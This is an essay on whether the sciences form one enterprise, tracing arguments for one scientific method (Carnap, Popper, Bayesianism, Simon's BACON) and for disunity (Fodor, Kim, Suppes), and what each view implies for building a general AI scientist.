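# The unity or disunity of science and whether there is a general scientific capability

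## What "unity of science" means and what a general AI scientist would be

The unity of science is the idea that physics, biology, economics and the other sciences are in some sense one enterprise. *The Unity of Science* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea from the early Greeks through the encyclopedias of the Enlightenment to the Vienna Circle. The Circle was a group of philosophers and scientists who, between the world wars, wanted one method and one language for all the sciences. Later the Stanford School, a loose group that included Nancy Cartwright, John Dupré, Peter Galison and Ian Hacking, argued that there are many sciences rather than one.

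The dispute now matters for engineering too, because research groups are building machines to do science. Some hope for a general AI scientist, a system that could take on problems in any field. They are assuming that doing science is one capability that a machine could learn. It may be, as swimming is, since someone who can swim in one lake can swim in the next. Or it may be more like being good at sport, which covers both archery and rowing, so that knowing someone is a good archer tells you little about how well they row.

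### Method, content and subject matter

People who say that science is unified may mean different things. In *Rethinking Unity as a 'Working Hypothesis' for Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher of archaeology Alison Wylie (1999) separates claims about the method of the sciences, claims about their content and claims about the world they study.

Unity of method is the thesis that all sciences find out about the world, or justify their claims, in the same way. These are two different theses, because a chemist and an epidemiologist might arrive at their ideas in very different ways but have to defend them by the same standard. A machine could use a shared standard to judge finished claims, but the standard would give it little help in coming up with them.

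Unity of content is the thesis that the laws and terms of every science can in principle be derived from those of a more basic one, with physics the most basic of all. Its classic statement is *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), in which the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam tried to make the thesis exact. They distinguished unity of language, in which the terms of every branch of science reduce to the terms of one, from the stronger unity of laws, in which the laws reduce as well. A still stronger kind would also require the laws of the basic science to be connected to one another, but they could not see how to make that precise and did not insist on it.

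Oppenheim and Putnam held that a theory T₂ reduces to a theory T₁ if T₂ contains terms that T₁ lacks, T₁ can explain every observation that T₂ explains, and T₁ is at least as well systematised, meaning roughly that any extra complexity in T₁ is matched by greater explanatory power. A micro-reduction is a reduction in which T₂ deals with wholes and T₁ with their parts, as when a theory of cells explains what a theory of organisms explains. Oppenheim and Putnam arranged the objects of science in six levels: social groups, multicellular living things, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. Micro-reductions can be done in steps, so if a theory of neurons explains the laws of psychology, biochemistry explains the neurons, and atomic physics explains the biochemistry, then psychology has been reduced to atomic physics.

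Unity of subject matter is the claim that there is one orderly world, in which larger things consist of smaller ones. Oppenheim and Putnam's programme needs this claim, because a theory about parts can replace a theory about wholes only if the wholes have those parts. The claim could be true even if the programme failed. One can accept that a forest consists only of atoms and still doubt that anybody will ever derive the laws of forest growth from atomic physics.

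Sciences can share a method without sharing content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the Vienna Circle, some of whose members wanted a shared method and language without a hierarchy of theories built on physics. Oppenheim and Putnam mention unity of method but set it aside. Wylie reads them as calling it doubtful, but their sentence is ambiguous. It comes right after a different thesis, that all scientific terms can be defined through sensations or observable qualities, and the doubt may apply only to that thesis.

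For a machine that is meant to do research, unity of content matters less than one might expect. Oppenheim and Putnam themselves say that even after a complete reduction it would be "hopelessly impractical" to work out one person's behaviour from elementary particles. A machine with a perfect command of physics would still have to learn ecology. Unity of method is more relevant, but it is a thesis about the sciences, while "able to do science" describes an investigator, so one could be true without the other. Even if all sciences shared one method, using it well on birds might take years of practice that using it on polymers does not supply. Philosophers and sociologists would call what those years teach a field-specific skill, meaning know-how that does not carry over to other fields without new learning. And even if the sciences had no method in common, a quick enough learner might still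 pick up their methods one after another.

Disunity of science is the thesis that the sciences differ in method, concepts or subject matter in ways that no single account removes. Scientific pluralism is the view that several methods, models or classifications can be legitimate and needed at once. Pluralists often compare models to maps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) explains. A map's purpose determines what the cartographer includes, so one valley can have several accurate maps. Monists, who oppose pluralism, think that science ultimately aims at a single complete account.

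### Singleness and harmonious integration

Ian Hacking thought the word "unity" covered two different ideas, which he distinguished in a 1989 lecture and again in a 1996 paper. *Hacking on Unity* (Pascual-Alba and Navarro, 2023) sets them out in detail. Singleness is being the only instance of a kind. Harmonious integration is the unity of parts that fit together, and Hacking's examples include concerts, novels and political platforms. The parts can still differ, as the violin and timpani parts of a concert do.

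Hacking listed eleven theses that people have defended about the unity of science and sorted them into metaphysical, epistemological, logical and historical ones. The metaphysical theses include the slogan "one world, one reality, one truth", the epistemological ones include reductionism, and the logical ones include the claims that there is only one scientific method and only one standard of reason. He denied that any of the eleven holds for the sciences as a whole, but he counted unification among the great intellectual achievements. He was interested in the variety of things that unify sciences, such as instruments. The scanning tunnelling microscope was at first useful only in metallurgy and then spread to cell biology, which gave the two fields a shared tool and a reason to talk to each other without making them one field.

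Other writers draw the same distinction in different terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts reductive unity, which requires a hierarchy with a fundamental level, with the weaker connective unity, which requires only links. Wylie, using Hacking's terms, says that criticism has weakened the case for the singleness of method, but that local connections between fields remain essential to research.

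The distinction is useful for machines because software can look unified when it is not. Behind one name and one login there may be a single competence that works on every problem, or there may be separate parts for chemistry and ecology that share a database. In the second case, the system is unified only in that its parts work together.

### What the builders have in mind

Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines an AI scientist as an AI system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments or computations, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. King adds that one must specify how much autonomy the system has, and distinguishes AI scientists from three more limited kinds of system. A scientific assistant supports single activities, such as a literature search, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out research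 in many steps on a computer but need not act on the physical world. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a fixed domain, usually to optimise something. For King, a program that predicts protein shapes is not an AI scientist just because its predictions are valuable, and a language model does not necessarily become one by writing a research paper.

King grades autonomy on a scale from 0, an ordinary calculating tool, to 5, a system that finds important problems and invents new methods with no human help in the discovery. He measures a system's generality separately, as "the range of domains and representations in which it operates", and does not require it in his definition of an AI scientist. Adam, which formed and tested hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes, therefore counts as an AI scientist although its domain was tiny. King's definition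 does not settle what "general" adds to "AI scientist".

Throughout the survey, King treats the scientific method as a single method that arose once, in seventeenth-century Europe, and that machines will automate. The method is a loop in which existing knowledge raises questions, the questions suggest hypotheses, the hypotheses call for experiments, and the results change what is known. But the machine King sketches to run this loop has separate modules for reading the literature, generating hypotheses, logical and statistical reasoning, simulation, designing experiments, controlling laboratory equipment and criticizing results, and it must choose how to represent a problem to suit the task. In Hacking's terms, King describes a single method carried out by integrated machinery.

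The best-known goal is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which grew out of a workshop in London in February 2020. Hiroaki Kitano's *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) set the goal, which King restates, of developing AI scientists by 2050 that make major discoveries with a high degree of autonomy, at or above the level of the best human scientists. *Dr. Hiroaki Kitano's Vision Behind a New Grand Challenge* (2021), an announcement from Sony AI, the company Kitano headed, described the target as science indistinguishable in quality from that of today's best researchers. The challenge does not require winning an actual Nobel Prize. King asks for a new and important discovery whose decisive idea came from the machine, independent confirmation, and success on more than one problem.

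Read literally, the headline goal does not require a general scientist. The best human scientists are mostly specialists, and a hundred narrow machines, each excellent in its own field, would seem to meet the goal. Generality enters through King's criteria for judging success, which include performance across new domains, instruments and tasks. According to Kitano, what AI scientists do may not resemble the human process and may amount to "an alternative form of science". If so, even a complete account of how human scientists work would not settle whether a machine needs one capability or many.

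### Base models, scaffolds, benchmarks and transfer

Most current systems have two layers. The base model is the trained AI model, typically a large language model that has learned from a large body of text on many subjects. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory, for instance by letting the model search a chemical database or send commands to a robot arm. Either layer can limit the range of subjects the system can handle. A broadly competent model may fail at ecology, for example, if its scaffold was built for chemistry and lacks the tools ecology requires.

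A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. It measures performance on those tasks. Whether a chemistry benchmark also measures something broader depends on whether scientific ability is one capability or many.

Transfer means doing better at one task because of what was learned on a different one. King wants tests of generality to measure transfer to a new instrument, organism, laboratory or whole field, with little special engineering for each change. A platform that experts must spend months programming for each new assay may be useful, but King would not call it general. King considers it weak evidence of transfer if a system applies its old optimising routine to a new set of dials, and much stronger evidence if it recognises that the new problem needs another kind of representation or experimental strategy.

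A model's ability to answer questions in many sciences does not by itself show transfer, meaning that learning one science improved its performance in another. A base model whose training text included ecology books may answer ecology questions well because of those books, without any help from what it learned about chemistry.

### Three readings of "general scientific capability"

A system might plan chemical syntheses, run them with a robot and find better reaction conditions than expert chemists do. Its owners might then ask it why frogs are vanishing from some ponds in a valley but not others, and give it the ecological literature, satellite images, acoustic recorders and a small fleet of autonomous vehicles. In the laboratory it could repeat a reaction a hundred times and change one condition at a time. In the valley, no two ponds are alike, last spring cannot be repeated, and a recorder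 picks up only the frogs that call near it. King warns that a system with no model of what its sensors could have missed may mistake a gap in the recordings for a fact about nature.

On the **one method** reading, general scientific capability is the command of one procedure that is valid everywhere. A candidate for the core of such a procedure is Bayesian experimental design, which King thinks well suited to AI scientists. The system considers each study design *d* that it could carry out and each outcome *y* that it might then observe. It multiplies the usefulness *U* of each outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the design with the highest total:

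$$d^* = \arg\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(y \mid d)}\,[\,U(d,y)\,]$$

Nothing in the formula is specific to chemistry. The design can be a temperature and a catalyst, or the places to hang twenty recorders. If this reading is right, the chemistry system needs new facts and new instruments to study the ponds, but no new way of working. Its mistakes should come from missing information and shrink as the information arrives. It would count against this reading if the system had the right facts, followed its procedure faithfully and still reached conclusions that ecologists could show to be unsound.

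But *P* and *U* have to come from somewhere, and for the ponds they come from knowing when frogs call, how far the sound carries and which explanations are worth considering. A defender of one method will say that this is background knowledge, to which the method applies. A sceptic will say that it is most of the science, and that a procedure general enough to cover both cases leaves out the hard part. The reading is also only about which procedure is valid. A system can have a valid procedure and use it badly, so the reading alone predicts less about performance than it seems to.

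The **one ability** reading drops the requirement of a common procedure. General scientific capability is a single competence that carries across fields, something like good judgement about problems and evidence. The methods may differ, with controlled experiments in one field and natural experiments or statistical models in another. The chemistry system may work in a completely different way at the ponds, but it should learn that way of working quickly and with little help. It should also do better there than a system that was worse at chemistry and had the same access to ecological material, and training that improves its scientific work in one field should improve it in the other. If the best chemistry systems turned out to be no better than average at ecology on equal terms, that would count against this reading.

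On the **many skills** reading, there is no such common competence, only many separate skills that one system happens to have. General capability is then either a harmonious integration of those skills or just a long list of them. How well the system does at the ponds depends on how much ecology its makers put into it, and once we know that, its record in chemistry doesn't help us predict its performance there. More chemistry training should leave its ability in ecology about the same. We should also expect odd gaps, where the system might give fluent advice on where to place the recorders but fail to allow for the frogs they can't pick up.

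A good result at the ponds would fit all three readings, since a system with a separate, excellent skill in ecology could do as well there as one with a single broad competence. To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to train the system further in one field and measure it in another, compare many systems across many fields, or set a problem that its makers and its training text could not have prepared it for. Such a problem might involve an unfamiliar instrument or an organism on which nobody has published. Intermediate positions are also possible. For example, skill in statistics might carry over from the flask to the pond while skill in choosing what to measure does not. "Able to do science" would then name a few capabilities, and some fields would share more of them than others.

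## Arguments for one scientific method

Most philosophers who have argued for one scientific method have meant that all sciences defend their claims in the same way, and have said little about how scientists come up with those claims. Rudolf Carnap, a logician in the Vienna Circle, gave the classic statement in 1934 when he wrote that all states of affairs are "known by the same method". Richard Creath, in *Metaphysics and the unity of science*, identifies Carnap's target as the sharp division that Wilhelm Windelband, Heinrich Rickert and others in a German tradition drew between the natural and human sciences. On their view, a physicist looks for general laws, whereas a historian studies particular people and events and has to grasp what they valued or meant.

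### One standard of justification

Carnap based his argument on a thesis about language that he called physicalism. It holds that a single language, which describes things and events by their place and time, can express every empirical statement. If he was right, a historian and a chemist test a challenged claim in the same way, by working out what people should observe if it is true and then looking. If fire destroyed a town in 1348, as a historian might claim, there should be observable evidence at particular places and times, such as a layer of charcoal under the later houses or a large entry for timber in the town's accounts. If a solution contains copper, as a chemist might claim, a drop of it should turn a flame green.

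A defender of the older view can reply that a historian's observations already depend on understanding. A reader has to recognise that a letter is ironic before using it as evidence of what its writer thought, and a description of the ink marks and dates can't show that it is ironic. Carnap's side can answer that the reader must still defend the ironic reading by pointing to other letters, which anyone can inspect. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that people without the historian's understanding could tell which other letters are relevant.

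Readers can easily take Carnap's thesis to claim more than his argument supports. Tuomas Tahko, in *Unity of Science* (2021), takes him to mean that the statements and explanations of every science reduce to those of physics. Pascual-Alba and Navarro think he wanted only a common kind of language, and quote him as having no objection to a division of labour between fields. Their reading fits better with a passage quoted by the philosopher Patrick Suppes in *Plurality of Science* (1978), where Carnap says that nobody can at present derive the laws of biology from those of physics, though he thinks attempts to prove this forever impossible have failed.

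Carnap's thesis is also only about justification. The philosopher Don Howard, in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, describes how Carnap and Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification" and confined philosophy of science to the second. They left the question of how people arrive at hypotheses to psychologists and historians. Hacking lists a single standard of reason and a single scientific method as separate unity theses. Carnap's argument supports the first much better than the second, although he used the word "method".

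Karl Popper, who knew the Vienna Circle and disagreed with many of its views, came closer to describing a procedure. His student Paul Feyerabend recalled that Popper began his lectures by saying there is no scientific method, and then taught one. In Popper's method, the scientist makes a bold conjecture, deduces an observable prediction from it, and tries to show that the prediction is false. This logic is valid in every field, because a hypothesis that implies a false prediction must itself be false.

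A hypothesis rarely implies an observation by itself, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out. An ecologist who predicts frog calls at a pond also assumes that the microphone works, that the night was warm enough and that a passing lorry did not drown out the frogs. If the recording is silent, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. To decide which to suspect, the ecologist has to know about microphones and frogs.

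### Coordination and reduction

Otto Neurath, a sociologist and economist in the Vienna Circle, sought a looser unity than Carnap did, aiming for "the maximum coordination of the sciences which remains possible". He preferred to picture the sciences as an encyclopedia, whose articles refer to one another without forming a single system, rather than as a pyramid with physics at the bottom. He pursued this idea by organising a series of international congresses between 1935 and 1941 and launching an encyclopedia of unified science.

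One of Neurath's examples was a forest fire. Predicting how far it will spread requires a meteorologist to forecast the wind, a botanist to estimate how dry the undergrowth is, and perhaps a sociologist to judge whether the villagers will fight the fire or run. None of them can make the prediction alone, so Neurath wanted them to combine their statements using a shared vocabulary, which he called a universal jargon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his aim as unity "at the point of action". This kind of unity doesn't require the meteorologist and the sociologist to work in the same way, and Wylie cites recent scholarship according to which Neurath cared more about coordinating methods than about having only one.

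But people who have to act on one another's conclusions need a common way of expressing how well supported those conclusions are. If the sociologist says that the villagers will probably stay, the others need to know how probable this is and how far to trust the estimate.

Oppenheim and Putnam looked for unity in the content of the sciences instead, through successive reductions from social groups down to elementary particles. They wanted to exclude trivial reductions, such as "explaining" the transparency of water by inventing a property, *Tran*, that belongs to the atoms of transparent things, and saying that all the atoms in water have it. They therefore allowed a theory at each level to use only the terms that scientists normally use at that level. Whether a reduction exists is then a factual question, and they thought the evidence made it credible, but did not establish, that science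 could be unified this way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later argued against this hypothesis.

Oppenheim and Putnam set aside unity of method, which they defined as the thesis that all the empirical sciences use the same standards of explanation, significance and evidence. Yet when they defended their own hypothesis, they listed factors on which the credibility of *any* empirical hypothesis depends, including its simplicity and the variety and reliability of the evidence for it. This list only makes sense if some standards of evidence hold in every field, and it does not depend on the success of their programme of reduction.

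### Bayes' rule as a universal method

The most developed attempt to turn such a list into a method is Bayesianism. A Bayesian scientist gives each hypothesis a probability and changes it when evidence comes in, using a rule that follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here *P(h)*, the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the new data. *P(d | h)*, the likelihood, is how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true. *P(d)* is how probable the data are overall, and *P(h | d)*, the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis after the new data.

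Suppose an ecologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a fungal disease has killed most of the frogs in a pond. She swabs one of the survivors. The swab has an 80% chance of being positive if the fungus is to blame and a 20% chance if something else is, because some frogs carry the fungus without harm. The swab is positive, so the probability that the fungus is to blame rises to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. If a swab from a second frog is also positive, and the two results are independent once we know the cause, it rises to about 87%.

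A chemist who suspects a contaminated catalyst, and who has the same prior and likelihoods as the ecologist, would get the same answers. Some of the factors that Oppenheim and Putnam listed also follow from Bayes' rule. Evidence is reliable when it is much more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Varied evidence is better because a second swab from a frog that has already tested positive would almost certainly be positive too, whatever killed the others, so it should hardly change the ecologist's mind.

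Another argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that everyone ought to reason like this. If your degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that each look fair to you but together lose you money whatever happens. A related argument covers how you change your beliefs over time. Neither argument depends on what the beliefs are about, so if they work, they work for ecologists and chemists alike. Critics doubt that betting is a good model of scientific belief, and the philosopher John Norton denies that there is any universal rule of induction.

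Even scientists who accept the rule can start from different priors. If a colleague of the ecologist started at 5%, the colleague would be at about 17% after one positive swab, 46% after two and 77% after three, by which point the ecologist would be at about 96%. Their estimates are converging, as Bayesians point out, but this requires repeated tests and agreement about the likelihoods. The figure of 20% for harmless infections comes from knowing a lot about frogs, and a colleague who thought the true figure was 80% would learn nothing from any number of swabs.

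Coming up with the hypotheses is a bigger problem. Suppose the frogs died of a weedkiller from a nearby farm, and nobody has thought of it. The ecologist's "something else" covers the weedkiller, but it also covers every other cause that nobody has listed. Bayes' rule can shift probability among the hypotheses somebody has written down, but it can't produce a new one. Similarly, the formula for Bayesian experimental design can only choose among the studies someone has listed, and testing the water for weedkiller may not be one of them.

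### Discovery as search

Carnap and Reichenbach would have been content to leave the invention of hypotheses to psychology. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, thought psychology could explain how scientists invent them, and that the explanation would be much the same for every field. He and Allen Newell had described problem-solving as search. A problem has a starting point, a set of permitted moves and a test for success, and the solver looks for a series of moves that passes the test. There are usually far too many series to try them all, so the solver relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but sometimes don't.

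Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow applied this to science in their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987). They argued that discovery is ordinary problem-solving, a search among possible laws or hypotheses, and needs no special creative faculty. They distinguished weak methods, which work on almost any subject but slowly, from strong methods, which are fast because they use detailed knowledge of one subject. A chemist with a routine problem will use strong methods. But at the edge of current knowledge there may be no strong methods, and then scientists in every field have to use the same weak ones. This is probably the best argument for a general method of discovery, because it implies that the method matters most in the newest science.

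Their evidence was a series of programs called BACON, which looked for laws in tables of numbers. The simplest version relied mainly on these heuristics:

- If a quantity has the same value in every case, treat that as a law.
- If two quantities increase together, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity increases while the other decreases, calculate their product.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit, *P*. Three imaginary planets have distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27.

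| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Neither *D* nor *P* is constant, but they increase together, so BACON calculates the ratio *D/P*. This decreases as *D* increases, so BACON multiplies the two and gets *D²/P*, which is 1, 2 and 3. *D²/P* increases while *D/P* decreases, so BACON multiplies those and gets *D³/P²*, which is 1 for every planet. That is Kepler's third law. Real planets obey it too. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes about 11.86 years to orbit it, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141.

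These rules are not specific to planets. Given the pressure and volume of a gas, the program detects that one rises as the other falls, multiplies them, and finds Boyle's law in a single step. King credits BACON with showing that forming mathematical laws could, "at least in restricted domains", be broken down into explicit operations for a machine.

The obvious objection is that the programmers gave BACON the right variables, and that choosing those variables and working out their values may be the hard part of the discovery. BACON's table had columns for distance and period, but none for the planets' colours, brightness or order of discovery. Nobody in Kepler's time could directly measure a planet's distance from the Sun. Astronomers had to work it out from where the planet appeared in the sky, and the natural way of doing so assumed that the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun.

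Simon's defenders reply that Kepler did not invent his variables either. He inherited distance and period from Copernicus and others, and it still took him years to find the law relating them, so finding it must have been a real part of the discovery. They add that Simon's side claimed only that heuristics like these are enough to get from the data to the law, however Kepler himself found it.

A more interesting reply is that a later version of BACON could introduce some variables of its own. Suppose the program is given only the names of three wires and two batteries, and the current that each combination produces. The currents are 6, 3 and 2 with the first battery, and 12, 6 and 4 with the second. The program can assign the numbers 6, 3 and 2 to the wires as values of a hidden property. At first this only restates the data, but dividing the second set of currents by these numbers gives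 2 every time, so the property made up for one battery also works for the other. Physicists call this property conductance.

That is a new concept, in a modest sense, but somebody still had to tell the program that wires and batteries were the things to distinguish and that current was the thing to measure. King says that getting a machine to change the language in which it represents a problem, and to invent concepts its designers did not specify, is still an unsolved challenge.

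Choosing variables may be just another search with its own heuristics, as Simon could argue, but that search quickly gets large. At the first step, BACON has one pair to compare if there are 2 variables and 190 if there are 20, most of them irrelevant. With noisy data it also needs a threshold for what counts as constant, and the more combinations it tries, the more likely it is to find one that looks constant by chance. An astronomer would rule out most of the pairs at once from what she knows about planets. In Simon's terms, she has a strong method, and it may account for most of her success.

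### Automating the method and its aims

King's 2026 survey continues this tradition most directly. King argues that machines can already carry out the individual components of the scientific method, and that integrating them will progressively automate the whole. He thinks science suits AI especially well, for reasons that apply to science in general. Science is abstract, like chess and Go, where machines already beat the best people. Its problems are restricted in scope, so a system working on one doesn't need to know about everything else. And the physical world doesn't try to deceive experimenters.

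These reasons support automating the sciences one at a time better than they support building a single general scientist. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same learning algorithm, but it trained a separate network for each game, and skill at one did not help with another. If science is like this, it could have one method and still require many skills. The point about restricted scope may even count against generality, because a system that can solve a problem by knowing only that problem's context needn't have anything that carries over to the next one. The point about nature's honesty applies well to physics and chemistry, but participants in psychology experiments sometimes lie, and so do firms that fill in economists' surveys.

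The argument from components also has a gap. Each step of the scientific method may well have a machine that can do it in some field, but it doesn't follow that one machine could do all the steps in every field. King sees integration as the central problem, and he concedes that people are still better at some things, including tacit experimental understanding and telling which questions are important rather than merely tractable. His conviction that there is one method doesn't settle whether integration will give machines these abilities or whether they are the parts of science that are hardest to generalise.

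Mario Krenn, a physicist who designs experiments with AI, and the philosopher Heather Champion start from the aims of science rather than its steps. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) proposes a research programme to turn understanding, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty into objectives that a computer can calculate and that apply to both human and artificial scientists. If the programme succeeded, AI scientists in every field could have the same goals, even if they pursued them differently.

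Two formulas for surprise already exist. Shannon's surprisal, −log₂ *P(d)*, measures how improbable an observation was. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes your beliefs, by comparing the posterior with the prior. The ecologist's first positive swab had a probability of 0.38, so its surprisal was about 1.4 bits, while its Bayesian surprise was only about 0.34 bits. An observation can even have high surprisal and no Bayesian surprise. The exact pattern of ripples on the pond at noon is extremely improbable, but it has no bearing on why the frogs died, so its Bayesian surprise is zero relative to her hypotheses. A machine that looked for high surprisal would therefore keep recording irrelevant details such as ripple patterns.

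Researchers have run into a version of this problem with curiosity. They have trained agents to play video games by rewarding them for actions whose results they can't yet predict. Krenn and Champion report that these agents can learn to play many games without seeing the score. But such an agent can get stuck in front of a screen of random static, which it will never learn to predict. Human curiosity seems to include some sense of what is worth being curious about, and nobody has a formula for that sense.

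Understanding is harder still. Krenn took his criterion for it from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory and can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. In 2021 he and his colleagues introduced Theseus, an algorithm that represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs and prunes the graphs until a person can see why the experiments work. Theseus found a way to entangle particles with two possible states and signal that the entanglement had succeeded. The physicists immediately saw the structure behind the solution and could extend it to particles with more states.

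So a philosophical definition helped to produce better physics, though in the same field as before. It did not help everywhere, even in physics. Another of Krenn's systems produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing ones, but after half a year of analysis the physicists still didn't understand why they worked. Krenn and Champion admit that the criterion is difficult to apply to a machine, because machines can do exact calculations easily. They turned it into a test of whether the machine can teach, but this test is too laborious to use on a large scale.

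They leave open whether the aims of science are the same across fields. They ask whether scientific interest depends on the field or has universal criteria, and whether anyone can identify novelty independently of the field. Their evidence comes from SciMuse, a project in which more than 100 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society helped to judge over 4,000 AI-generated ideas. Even with these ratings, they can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

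Researchers could also study method itself by writing different rules for doing science as policies for an artificial scientist, running each policy in simulated worlds, and comparing the discoveries. If one policy did best in nearly every world, that would favour a universal method, and if different policies did best in different worlds, that would favour several. However, the result would depend on which worlds the researchers chose, and they would need to know a good deal about the sciences to choose worlds that resemble the real one.

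The arguments for one method establish a thin common form. In every field, people can propose hypotheses, work out what they should observe, and revise their confidence according to what they find. This form has some content, because Bayes' rule forbids some inferences that people really make, and three rules of thumb are enough to find Kepler's law in a table of numbers. Suppes was therefore too harsh in thinking that any account of method general enough to cover all the sciences was likely to be trivial. But the ecologist also had to know how many healthy frogs carry the fungus, and somebody had to put the distances in the table. The arguments don't show whether an investigator who had only the common form could learn such things quickly in an unfamiliar field. Answering that takes evidence about how investigators actually learn.

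## Arguments that the sciences are disunified

Long before the Vienna Circle, the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who founded positivism, thought that each fundamental science had its own research methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many later positivists disagreed with him. Most of the arguments for disunity that philosophers discuss today date from the 1970s or later. They dispute different kinds of unity, including unity in the laws of the sciences, in their methods and in the make-up of the world. Hardly any of their proponents were asking whether one investigator could be good at every science, so how the arguments bear on that question is not obvious.

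### Laws that do not reduce

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor responded to Oppenheim and Putnam. The special sciences are all the sciences except basic physics. Fodor accepted that every event they study is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism, but he denied that their laws must therefore reduce to laws of physics.

Take a law of economics on which situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce it in Fodor's sense, somebody has to find physical kinds P₁ and P₂ for which all three of these hold as laws:

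$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x \qquad P_1x \rightarrow P_2x$$

The double arrows are "bridge laws", which match each economic kind with a physical kind, and the single arrow is an ordinary law of physics. P₁ has to pick out a natural kind, by which Fodor roughly meant a kind that appears in the laws of some science. Objects that have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower don't form a natural kind, because no science has a law about them.

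Fodor's example was Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. If a gold coin and a copper coin have the same face value, people spend the copper and hoard the gold. Tahko mentions that Oppenheim and Putnam had cited this law in favour of reduction, since the preferences of individual buyers seem to explain it. But Fodor was asking whether the law could be reduced to physics. People have made monetary exchanges with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques, and the physical descriptions of these events have nothing interesting in common. A bridge law for "monetary exchange" would need a long list of physical descriptions joined by "or", covering every kind of money that anyone could possibly use. Fodor imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who might, at the end of history, list the exchanges that had actually taken place. Even then, the exchanges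 on the list wouldn't form a natural kind, and the list would leave out exchanges that might have happened but didn't.

The argument runs:

1. Some sciences make true and useful generalisations about events that have nothing in common physically.
2. The physical differences between these events often don't matter to whether the generalisation is true, or to how well the evidence supports it.
3. Reducing such a generalisation to physics would take a physical kind to match each of its terms.
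4. There is very probably no such kind, so the generalisation doesn't reduce.

Fodor called this an empirical argument and admitted that the world could turn out otherwise. He also liked how it explained exceptions to laws such as Gresham's. If the good money consists of salt blocks and the cellar floods, the hoard dissolves and the law fails for reasons outside economics.

Many physical kinds can realise one higher-level kind, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Fodor expected this to be true of psychology, since a suitable machine might have a person's psychology without having neurons. He complained that this put the unity of science "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation", and that nobody had meant it to be refutable by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. Simon's programs, which are the best evidence for a general method of discovery, therefore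 also gave Fodor a reason to doubt reduction.

Jaegwon Kim (1992) gave the best-known reply in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, using the example of jade. "Jade" is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Suppose people have looked at millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have no evidence that nephrite is green, because "jade is green" is two laws in one sentence. Kim thought pain had the same problem. If one mechanism produces pain in humans and a quite different one produces it in Martians, then learning that random sharp pains make humans anxious tells us little about Martians. He concluded that psychology would break up into separate theories for separate kinds of creature.

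If Kim is right, psychology isn't the independent science Fodor took it to be. But this is a rather odd defence of the unity of science, because it leaves us with more sciences than we started with. Kim's argument also works less well for money than for pain. Economists can learn something about banknotes from evidence about coins, because Gresham's law depends on what people think each kind of money is worth and on whether shops must accept both at face value, neither of which depends on what the money is made of. Fodor replied in 1997, as Tahko reports, that jade is a closed list of two minerals, whereas the list of things that could realise pain is open-ended.

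Other critics have attacked the argument itself. Elliott Sober (1999) held that a reductionist thesis follows from one of its premises. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists more recent objections that question the phenomenon. Tahko's own objection is that Fodor talks about predicates, the words a science uses, and there is no reason to think that every useful word in economics names a genuine kind. Someone can believe that everything consists of physical things and still accept economists' vocabulary. This seems right, and Fodor would probably agree with most of it, since he was a token physicalist. He and Tahko differ mainly over how strong a claim the phrase "unity of science" should stand for.

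### Methods too general or too narrow

Fodor's argument is about laws and barely touches on how scientists work. Patrick Suppes addressed method in *The Plurality of Science*. He granted that cosmologists and psychologists who study motivation use the same arithmetic, calculus and probability theory, which he thought was the most plausible case for unity. But nearly all the mathematics scientists use is elementary, and knowing that two fields share it tells you very little about how either works.

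The sciences differ in their experimental methods. Suppes said that experts in one discipline generally can't read another's handbooks of experimental method, and that these disciplines can be quite narrow. For example, solid-state physicists can't follow detailed accounts of method from other parts of physics, and physiological psychologists know almost nothing about how to construct an educational test. Suppes's daughter, who was taking a PhD in neurophysiology, gave him a subscription to a journal that was supposed to explain the field. After trying several times to read it, he decided that it was only for people in nearby disciplines.

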